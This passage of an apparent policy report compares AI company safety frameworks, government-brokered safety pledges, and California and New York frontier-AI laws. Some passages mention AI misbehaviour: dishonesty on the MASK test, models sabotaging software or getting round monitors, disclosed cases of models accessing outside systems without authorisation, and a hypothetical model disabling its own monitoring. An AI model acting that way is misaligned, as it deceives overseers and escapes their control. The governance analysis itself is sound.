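Meta also shows that Google could have defined its research threshold. One of Meta's tests for loss of control uses almost the same phrase, AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Meta explains in a footnote that this would mean models reaching about the highest scores that new benchmarks can measure within six months of the benchmarks' publication. In each of several fields, this would have to happen with at least two of the latest benchmarks released within an 18-month period. The definition is imperfect because it depends on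 how hard other people make their tests, but outsiders could apply it without the company's internal data, as they never could with Google's "2x".

In version 2, Meta promised to justify its changes in the changelog. The changelog entry for version 2 lists the biggest changes, including the removal of "Do not release", but gives no reasons for any of them.

### Files replaced under the same label

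The changelog also omits a revision. Meta published version 1.1 on 3 February 2025, and in March it replaced the file with a different text that had the same version number. Zhu compared the two and found that Meta had deleted the words "match or", which narrowed the scope of the whole framework from models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available to only those that exceed them.

This was a large exemption for a company that isn't always in the lead. If Meta had built a model that matched its best competitor's, including in its ability to help with a cyberattack, the March text wouldn't have applied to it. Meta also changed the ban on releasing high-risk models to refer to contributing to a "threat scenario" instead of a "catastrophic outcome". That may have made the ban slightly easier to trigger, because a scenario only has to be a plausible route to the outcome.

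Meta's changelog for version 2 lists the text of 3 February as the initial version and has no entry for March. Yet it describes the old framework in the March terms, as covering models "that exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Anyone who relied on the changelog would conclude that the scope had been this narrow from the start.

Version 2 mostly fixes the scope. It covers any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It also covers a model trained with fewer if that model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or if it matches a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe.

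Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label, and judged only the two Meta edits to be material. Most of the others were harmless. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Anthropic changed a line in a table of contents. xAI removed the abbreviation AISI, used for government AI safety institutes, from a list of organisations that had helped identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. Readers need both the old and new files to tell whether an edit corrected a surname or narrowed the scope, but a company that replaces a file usually leaves only the new one on its website. Zhu recovered Meta's two files from the Internet Archive.

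### xAI's revisions without a changelog

xAI has published five versions of its framework, from a draft of February 2025 to the text of June 2026. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account for any of the four revisions, so there are no stated reasons to assess. In total, xAI weakened, removed or relocated 43 existing commitments, strengthened 23 and added 22.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders red-team its safeguards. It replaced that commitment in August, and Zhu coded the new text as weaker because it changed who has to do the testing. An outside tester has less reason than the company to accept a safeguard that has only withstood a few familiar attacks. Without an explanation from xAI, it's impossible to know whether the company had trouble finding testers, disliked their results or wanted more freedom.

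In June 2026 xAI removed a numerical condition for deployment from its policy. It had previously required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether a model will say things that it has elsewhere shown it doesn't believe. Under the new version, xAI applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria", with "a margin of security", to decide whether each risk it identifies is acceptable. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's term, so xAI may have been adapting its policy to European rules.

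The old limit was already weak, since a model that lied in 490 of 1,000 test cases would have passed. xAI didn't derive the figure from any estimate of how much dishonesty would be dangerous, and it is hard to think of an argument for setting it there. The test was also a poor measure of the risk. A model that tells the truth in most test conversations might still sabotage software or get round a monitor, and a model that often tells small lies might never do either. xAI could also have trained a model to do well on this test without making it more honest elsewhere.

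Meta adopted a similar number two months before xAI dropped its own. In version 2, Meta gives "at least 40% on MASK" as an example of its criteria for models that have reached certain levels of ability. If this is the share of honest answers, a model could be dishonest or evasive in most cases and still meet the criterion, so adding the number doesn't necessarily put Meta's models under much tighter control.

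xAI did give up a condition that others could show it had failed. If an independent researcher had run MASK on a released model and measured a dishonesty rate of 55 percent, xAI would have had to dispute the measurement or admit that it had broken its policy. No test result can show that a model violates a general criterion whose terms xAI interprets for itself. This is a real loss of accountability, though the change removed little protection. Google's edit to its research threshold was different because the "2x" and the dates described the danger itself, and a doubling in the speed of AI progress would be alarming.

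xAI's limit would have been most useful as a first step. The company had written that it planned "to add additional thresholds tied to other benchmarks", which could have covered sabotage, evasion of monitoring or other behaviour that MASK doesn't test. The general criterion replaced both the limit and that plan.

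## Pledges brokered by governments, from 2023 to 2026

Three times since 2023, governments have persuaded a group of AI companies to sign a shared list of safety promises. The Biden administration announced the first list, the White House voluntary commitments, in July 2023. Britain and South Korea announced the second, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the third at the White House. Only the Seoul list includes a promise not to develop a model if the company can't make it safe enough. The 2026 accord has the firmest promise of an outside audit but no promise to publish the results.

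News reports gave the two-page 2026 accord, which has the signatures on one page, two titles. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, files it under the same name, so this is the better title to cite. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

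| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies in July, 15 by September | 16 companies at first, 20 later | 6 companies |
| Outside testing | Red-teaming that draws on independent experts | Red-teaming by outsiders as well as staff; other external evaluations "as appropriate" | An independent auditor or evaluator must assess the safety controls |
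| Risk thresholds | None | Each company sets its own | None |
| Stopping development | No promise | No development or deployment if the company can't keep risks below its thresholds | No promise |
| Public reporting | A report on each significant new model | A safety framework, with public explanations of changes | None in the accord |
| Timing | From signing until regulation covers the same issues | Framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | No dates at signing; dates in December 2026 and January 2027 added later |
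| Enforcement | None | None | None |

### Outside testing

In 2023 the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" for major releases, covering dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. O'Brien and Miller, reporting on the announcement, noted that the companies hadn't said who would audit their technology or hold them accountable. The companies already red-teamed their models before release, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, so a company could have kept this promise without changing its practices.

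The July wording also left out many models because it covered only those more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4. A company behind the leaders could release its best model yet without the pledge requiring it to run any tests. When the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced more signatories that September, the administration changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. This strengthened the pledge by extending it to companies that might never have built a model more powerful than all those already released.

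At Seoul, the companies repeated their promise to red-team. They also agreed that their risk assessments should consider external evaluations "as appropriate", which lets each company decide whether to consider them.

The 2026 accord is stronger because it has no such qualifier. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of control:

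1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

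The third layer goes further than the review Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy, which covered only procedural compliance. An auditor under the accord could report that a company had installed a filter exactly as planned but that the filter didn't stop anyone. But the auditor assesses only the controls, and no company has to ask an outsider whether its model is safe enough to release. In a 2023 survey, 98 percent of experts supported that kind of audit.

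The accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment through reviews of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, the firm that reviews the controls also helped to design them. Desai's company sells accredited audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the objection is valid. Ten days before the signing, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for outside safety evaluations, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients. The partnership doesn't mean Accenture's evaluators will be lenient, but Desai thinks assessors should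 disclose such relationships before they begin, and the accord has no provision for this.

### The dates added in December

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it, but the White House published some in early December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

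These dates make the accord more precise, and they show that a pledge can get stronger after everyone has signed it. They also leave the companies a lot of room. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and meet its own deadline before the auditor had looked at anything. Of the five items, a company has to announce only the roadmap, so outsiders may have to take its word for the rest. And "aim to" is on the second rung of Zhu's ladder of verbs, although calling a board meeting is entirely within a company's power.

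### Thresholds and stopping

The 2023 commitments set no limit on the risk a company would accept and included no promise to stop. At Seoul the companies agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

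The pledge the companies made at Seoul has no exception for what competitors do. OpenAI has since adopted its competitor clause, and Anthropic no longer promises to delay a dangerous model when a careless rival is close behind. Both changes seem to conflict with the pledge. OpenAI could reply that it may use its clause only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic could reply that each signatory chooses its own thresholds, but this is harder to accept because the purpose of choosing a threshold was to say in advance what the company would not do. Nobody has the authority to decide whether either company has broken the pledge.

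The accord sets no thresholds and includes no promise to stop. The nearest equivalent is in its first layer, where companies promise controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this wording to recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including four cases in which Anthropic's models had accessed outside systems without authorisation. Such failures are visible, so outsiders could tell if a company's controls hadn't worked, but the promise doesn't commit the company to any particular response, such as withdrawing the model.

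The accord left the Seoul commitments in place. All six of its signatories had also signed those commitments, Nvidia after the summit, and their promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model still stands, so we can't treat the missing clause as a deletion in Zhu's sense. The accord does show what the companies and the American government chose to put in writing two years later, after several public incidents.

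### What "morally binding" amounts to

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes the remark that it was "almost like a constitution". In the terms that Abbott and colleagues use, the accord creates no legal obligation and, unlike most constitutions, delegates no authority to a court or other outside body that could rule on a violation. The external auditors come closest to such a body, but they report to the company's own board.

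Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Duball also noticed that when Trump spoke about dealing with harmful uses of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. In principle, the commission could sue a company for breaking any of the three pledges.

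In practice the commission would need a promise specific enough for it to prove a breach. It would struggle to prove that a company's internal controls weren't "robust", but it could easily establish that a company hadn't hired an auditor by 31 December. The new dates could therefore make enforcement easier, if the government chose to attempt it. The accord doesn't ask signatories to write the audit into their own safety frameworks, but if a company did so, California's SB 53 would require it to comply.

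Otherwise, "morally binding" means that a company may be embarrassed if it breaks its word. The threat of embarrassment has some force with six well-known companies whose executives signed in front of the press, but less if the public never learns what the auditors found.

### How companies kept the earlier pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a scoring rubric and used it to grade sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. Fifteen of the companies had signed in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average score was a little over 50 percent.

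The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. They had promised to invest in protection against hackers and insiders, but a company can do this well without describing it in public, and some secrecy is sensible because a detailed account of the defences might help a thief. A zero therefore means that outsiders have no evidence the company kept its promise. The companies could have avoided much of this doubt by agreeing in 2023 on what each would disclose.

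The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required a document by a set date. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks. Twenty companies had signed by then, so by that count at least eight had missed the deadline. xAI met it with only a draft. Still, the number of companies with a published framework had quadrupled from three before Seoul. The contents were much less impressive, with a median score of 18 percent from SaferAI.

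Companies have also neglected the part of the Seoul text in which they agreed to be transparent about changes to their approach to safety, "including their reasons, through public updates". Zhu found no public explanation for any of xAI's revisions, and Meta gave no reasons for its 2026 changes. Both companies seem to have broken a promise they could have kept by publishing a few paragraphs. This part of the pledge could have done a great deal to discourage silent changes, and anyone with an internet connection can check whether a company has kept it.

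### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments concerns the timing of Google's safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 and took more than a month to publish a detailed report. That August, sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. They objected to the late report and to the lack of information about which outsiders had tested the model.

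Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties. It had earlier described the March release as experimental and said it would publish the documentation when it made the model generally available.

The parliamentarians had the stronger argument about the purpose of a safety report, which is most useful before people are exposed to the risk, and members of the public were already using the model. Google had a reasonable case on the wording, because the companies hadn't agreed at Seoul on how soon they would report or whether an experimental release counted as deployment. They could have settled both questions in one sentence, for instance by promising to publish a report on or before the day that anyone outside the company could use a model. Without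 that sentence, Google could publish five weeks after its critics thought the report was due and still consider it on time.

### How wording weakens in negotiation

A shared pledge needs the consent of everyone who signs it, so the least willing company has the most influence over each clause. Suppose a government asks sixteen companies to let outside auditors block a release. Ten would agree, four would accept an auditor who can only give advice, and two don't want an auditor at all. The government could publish the strong clause with ten signatures. If it wants all sixteen, it needs wording that the last two can accept, such as a promise to use external evaluations "as appropriate". The ten willing companies then sign the weak clause too, so they never commit to the audit they would have accepted.

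International climate negotiations have produced well-documented examples of weakened commitments. At the 2021 summit in Glasgow, countries were about to agree to a "phase-out" of coal power that lacks carbon capture. India objected in the final hours, and the agreed text called instead for a "phase-down", which set no end point for any country.

The AI pledges are worded in ways that help negotiators reach agreement. Some promise only effort, such as the 2023 pledge to "work toward" sharing information about risks. Others let each company set its own thresholds, as at Seoul. Negotiators can also postpone a disagreement. At Seoul, more than two dozen governments agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. The final statement of that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

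A pledge should be stronger when fewer companies have to agree to it, but the negotiating government's position also matters. The accord needed the agreement of only six companies, the fewest of the three pledges, yet it has an audit clause but no thresholds. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A government that doesn't intend to legislate has little leverage over a reluctant company.

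### Can a loose pledge prepare the ground for law?

Supporters of the 2023 commitments presented them as a first step. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, strongly supported them and hoped they would "set the stage" for binding measures (*Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*). The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes. The administration announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

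The order came three months later and required the developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. But Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress never passed the legislation. So the pledge did lead to a binding federal rule, which lasted about fifteen months.

The Seoul summit provides better evidence for this defence. Governments there asked companies to publish a recognisable kind of document, and most of the companies that now have one wrote it after the summit. California's legislature could then require large developers to publish and follow such a document without inventing the idea or imposing an unfamiliar practice. Legislators might have acted without Seoul, since three leading companies already had frameworks, but a law is easier to pass when a dozen companies are doing roughly what it requires. A stricter pledge that only three companies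 signed might have achieved less.

A loose pledge can also give a government a reason to delay regulation, and the 2026 accord may be doing so. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. The 2023 commitments were meant to be replaced by regulation, but the accord's signatories agreed only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only regulation, robust legal liability and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the danger.

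The defence is therefore convincing for Seoul and much less so for the accord. The accord also has few signatories. Microsoft and Amazon signed both earlier pledges but not this one, and no company from outside the United States signed it, whereas the Seoul signatories included China's Zhipu AI and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The accord could still give legislators experience with audits. If six companies hire outside auditors and let them examine their safety controls, those companies will find it hard to tell a legislature that such audits are impractical. But that experience would be useful only if the legislature knew what the auditors were allowed to examine and what they found, and so far no signatory has to tell it.

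## California and New York: from a ban on unsafe release to a duty to publish

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to forbid the release of large AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would have written a central promise of the first company frameworks into law, with no exception based on what rivals were doing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable but requires it to publish and follow its policy. New York's legislature also voted for a release ban, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal.

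### SB 1047 as introduced

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise it needed strong security, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. Even with these safeguards, it could not start training or release the finished model while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

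Wiener's bill was stricter than most company frameworks because it put the burden of proof on the developer. A company typically adds safeguards once its tests suggest a dangerous ability, whereas the bill required them unless the developer could rule the ability out. Anthropic has since reported that it often can't tell from its tests whether a model has such an ability. Under the bill, a developer with ambiguous results would still have had to meet every duty.

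The protocol also had to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue standards, and the Attorney General would have to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

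### The amendments of August 2024

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill over concerns that it might hamper innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would weaken America's global lead in technology.

In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) proposed that the state require companies to publish a safety protocol but not "prescribe or enforce what is in it". In return, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if defects in its protocol had materially contributed to it. Anthropic called this trade the core of its proposal. It also wanted to eliminate the new agency, limit lawsuits before any harm had occurred, and give companies 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours.

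Wiener accepted some of these requests. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes from the point of view of the bill's supporters.

The protocol originally had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. The amended bill instead required "reasonable care", a common standard in negligence law, which shifted the test from how likely the protocol was to work to how sensibly the developer behaved. A company that followed good practice, but whose safeguards failed in a way nobody had foreseen, would therefore have had a better defence after the amendment. The change removed some protection, though courts have long experience of judging reasonable care. Courts would also have had to consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of its peers, which might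 not have been a demanding test, since SaferAI gave the industry's median framework a score of 18 percent.

Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its most important jobs to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. The retreat was smaller than it sounds because the agency could issue binding rules for auditors, while the division could only have issued guidance.

The amendments changed what the state could do before any harm occurred. Under the February text, it could seek a fine for any violation, but a court could issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The amended bill required harm or imminent risk for most fines on developers, but no longer for injunctions. If a company had released a model without the required tests and nobody was hurt or in immediate danger, it could have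 faced a large fine under the February text. Under the amended bill, the Attorney General would have had to ask a court to order the tests, and Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury.

When both houses passed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August, it no longer required developers to refrain from training a dangerous model. But legislators had kept the release ban and extended it to almost any use besides training and testing, so a company could not have used such a model for its own research either. They had also strengthened the bill by requiring developers to publish their protocols, with redactions, instead of only sending them to an agency, and by starting annual outside audits in 2026, two years earlier than the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*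 had proposed.

In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw substantial problems with the bill's underlying design.

### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". But he thought that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

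Newsom was right that a small model can be dangerous, but that objection applies even more strongly to SB 53, which he later signed. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His objection to strict standards better explains why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, because SB 53 doesn't require models to meet any safety standard.

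### SB 53 and the lost audit

When the Senate first passed SB 53 in May 2025, by 37 votes to 0, the bill was about protecting whistleblowers and planning a public computing cluster. In July, after an expert group convened by Newsom recommended more transparency, Wiener added a duty to publish a safety protocol. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that, unlike SB 1047, the new bill did not make large developers liable for the harms of their models. California was now close to adopting the publication duty Anthropic had proposed a year earlier, but without the liability that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal.

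The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then tried to strengthen the bill. Its *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, proposed that from 2030 each large developer undergo an annual outside audit to check whether it was following its own protocol. The committee chose 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Under the version summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the auditor would also have sent the Attorney General a summary of the findings.

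The audit requirement lasted less than seven weeks. The Assembly removed it on 2 September and rewrote much of the rest of the bill three days later, according to the bill summaries and the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). In its September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee listed thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table shows some of the most important changes, and one that broadened the bill.

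| | Drafts of summer 2025 | Law signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety document | A protocol that describes the developer's practices "in specific detail" | A framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue at which the main duties apply | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
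| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Theft of model weights | Developer must report it | Developer must report it if it results in death or injury |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

The theft rule is hard to defend. If criminals stole a model's weights and used them in an attack six months later, the rule might not require the developer to tell the state until after the attack, when a warning would be much less useful. A separate rule requires developers to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the developer would first have to recognise that the theft posed such a risk.

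The audit would have been weak, because it was more than four years away and would have measured each company only against its own document. But no other provision would have had an outsider routinely check whether companies were keeping their promises. Without it, the state has to rely on company reports and whistleblowers. Legislators also narrowed the whistleblower protections. Contractors lost them, as did employees whose jobs don't involve managing the risk of serious incidents.

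The legislature passed the bill with these changes on 13 September, two days after the committee met and warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that in November Wiener could not recall key details of the last-minute changes to the whistleblower rules. Even so, the committee's analysis, available before the vote, showed that the audit had been removed and the maximum fine cut to a tenth of its former size. OpenAI's changelog that year was much less informative, omitting ten material changes.

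### The duties to comply and to justify changes

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, uses third parties and protects unreleased weights. The duty to comply seems to have been a late improvement, since the committee's July summary mentioned only writing, implementing and publishing. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document or making a prohibited false statement. The fine depends on how severe the violation is.

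The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies subject to the main duties, at no more than 0.2 percent of each company's annual revenue. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and a first fine could have reached 10 percent of that cost, so its maximum first fine would have been at least ten times as high.

SB 53 is, however, stricter than SB 1047 about changes to the safety document. The vetoed bill required a developer that materially modified its protocol to publish the new text within 30 days. SB 53 also requires a justification for the change. In principle, this addresses silent changes, because a company that removes a safeguard has to disclose the removal and explain it.

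A company can change its safety framework before it publishes its reasons. It could loosen the framework on 1 June, release a model under the new terms on 10 June and explain the change on 30 June. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model, but it wouldn't need anyone's approval for the looser rule. The law doesn't clearly require a separate reason for each edit, so a company that made forty changes might justify them all in one paragraph. A list of changes would make omissions easier to catch, but the law doesn't require one.

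In the changelog for its 2026 framework revision, Meta disclosed that it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" but gave no reason. If Meta uses this framework to comply with SB 53 and hasn't published its reasons elsewhere, the changelog doesn't seem to provide the justification the law requires.

### Four texts of New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. The bill prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people.

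In December, Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with that of California's SB 53, with few changes, Issie Lapowsky reported for the news site Transformer. New York governors can negotiate such edits with legislators before deciding whether to sign a bill. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

The two sides reached a deal later that month. Hochul signed the legislature's original text on condition that legislators amend it the following year. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the original with the final version.

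| | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Deal, December 2025 | Amendments signed 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Safety document | "Safety and security protocol" | "Framework" that describes the developer's general approach | Plan that explains in "detail" how the developer will "handle" risks | "Frontier AI framework" that describes how the developer handles risks |
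| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million for any violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if someone's life is at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Main test of which developers are covered | Spending on computing power | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue | Annual revenue above $500 million |

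Switching from computing costs to revenue exempts some developers that might be just as dangerous. A start-up could spend $2 billion of its investors' money on a model and avoid the main duties because it hadn't yet sold anything. Hochul's proposal and the final version also omit the original bill's provisions on distillation. One of Lapowsky's sources said this let China "off the hook", since the provisions would have covered companies such as DeepSeek.

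### What New York's legislators won back

According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the 72-hour deadline was one of the significant reversals. Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Under the deal, companies must also report when they reasonably believe one has occurred. If engineers find strong signs that a model has been disabling its own monitoring, the company can't spend two weeks confirming it before telling the state.

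Anthropic argued in 2024 that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people responding to an incident. That is a fair concern about a long report, but the first notice can be short. California lets companies amend their reports later, and the same rule would address much of the problem in New York.

The small change from "approach" to "handle" could matter in court. A company might describe its approach to biological risk as careful, science-based and proportionate without naming anything it does. A company that must explain in detail how it handles the risk should at least have to say which tests it runs and what happens if a model fails them.

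New York also gave a regulator more power than California did. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, New York reduced the law's obligations but increased its delegation, so the office could gradually make vague duties more precise. It can't restore the release ban, because that would be a different kind of rule from a reporting requirement.

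### Who lobbied for what

The American Prospect reports that the venture capitalist Ron Conway and the industry group Tech:NYC held fundraisers for Hochul in the weeks before her proposal. Conway had opposed the bill for months. A Tech:NYC representative had told the *New York Times* that the group wanted the bill to resemble California's law more closely. Lapowsky's sources, however, said the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language and that Hochul went further than it had asked.

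A network backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. The week Hochul sent her edits, a political committee funded by the firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. One source who had seen the edits guessed that the committee had "scared her". Bores had also raised $250,000 for Hochul, and Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on her decisions. The timing suggests that the money may have changed her mind, but doesn't prove it. She could have preferred California's text because it had already survived a similar fight, or because the same rules in both states would be easier for companies to follow.

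In California, the Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed SB 53 or asked for amendments. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said that OpenAI's complaints about "stifling innovation" looked even weaker once the bill no longer required audits. Supporters included labour unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic.

In August 2024, a year before it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic told Newsom that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It wanted harder incentives as well, such as liability for catastrophes. When it endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic didn't completely abandon its earlier position, because the bill's fines for breaking a framework go beyond public disapproval.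 But the fines don't address the problem it had warned about, which was companies promising too little.

### The case for the narrower laws

Supporters of SB 53 can argue that a law with modest duties is better than a strict bill that the governor vetoes, as happened with SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and gave companies' promises legal force. Its supporters also described its requirements as minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily, which made it harder to claim that the law would ruin the industry.

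The narrower law may also be easier to enforce. To enforce SB 1047's release ban before a disaster, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that a model's risk was unreasonable while experts for each side disagreed about the tests. Under SB 53, the state can compare what a company wrote with what it did, which is more realistic for a small team. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could implement the law only with additional funding.

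It's less clear that legislators had to give up so much. Both houses passed SB 1047 in California and the RAISE Act, with its release ban, in New York, so the obstacle each time was the governor. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom did not threaten to veto an audit requirement that would start in 2030. In New York, one source described Hochul's proposal as "take it or leave it", yet legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. A modest first law can also make the next one weaker. SB 53's backers had seen it as a minimum standard, but Hochul used its text to replace New York's stronger bill.

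SB 53's advantage in enforcement also depends on how specific companies make their commitments. It is fairly easy to prove that a company skipped a test it had promised to run by a certain date, but proving that it failed to conduct "appropriate" testing is nearly as hard as proving that a risk was unreasonable.

### How fines can reward vague promises

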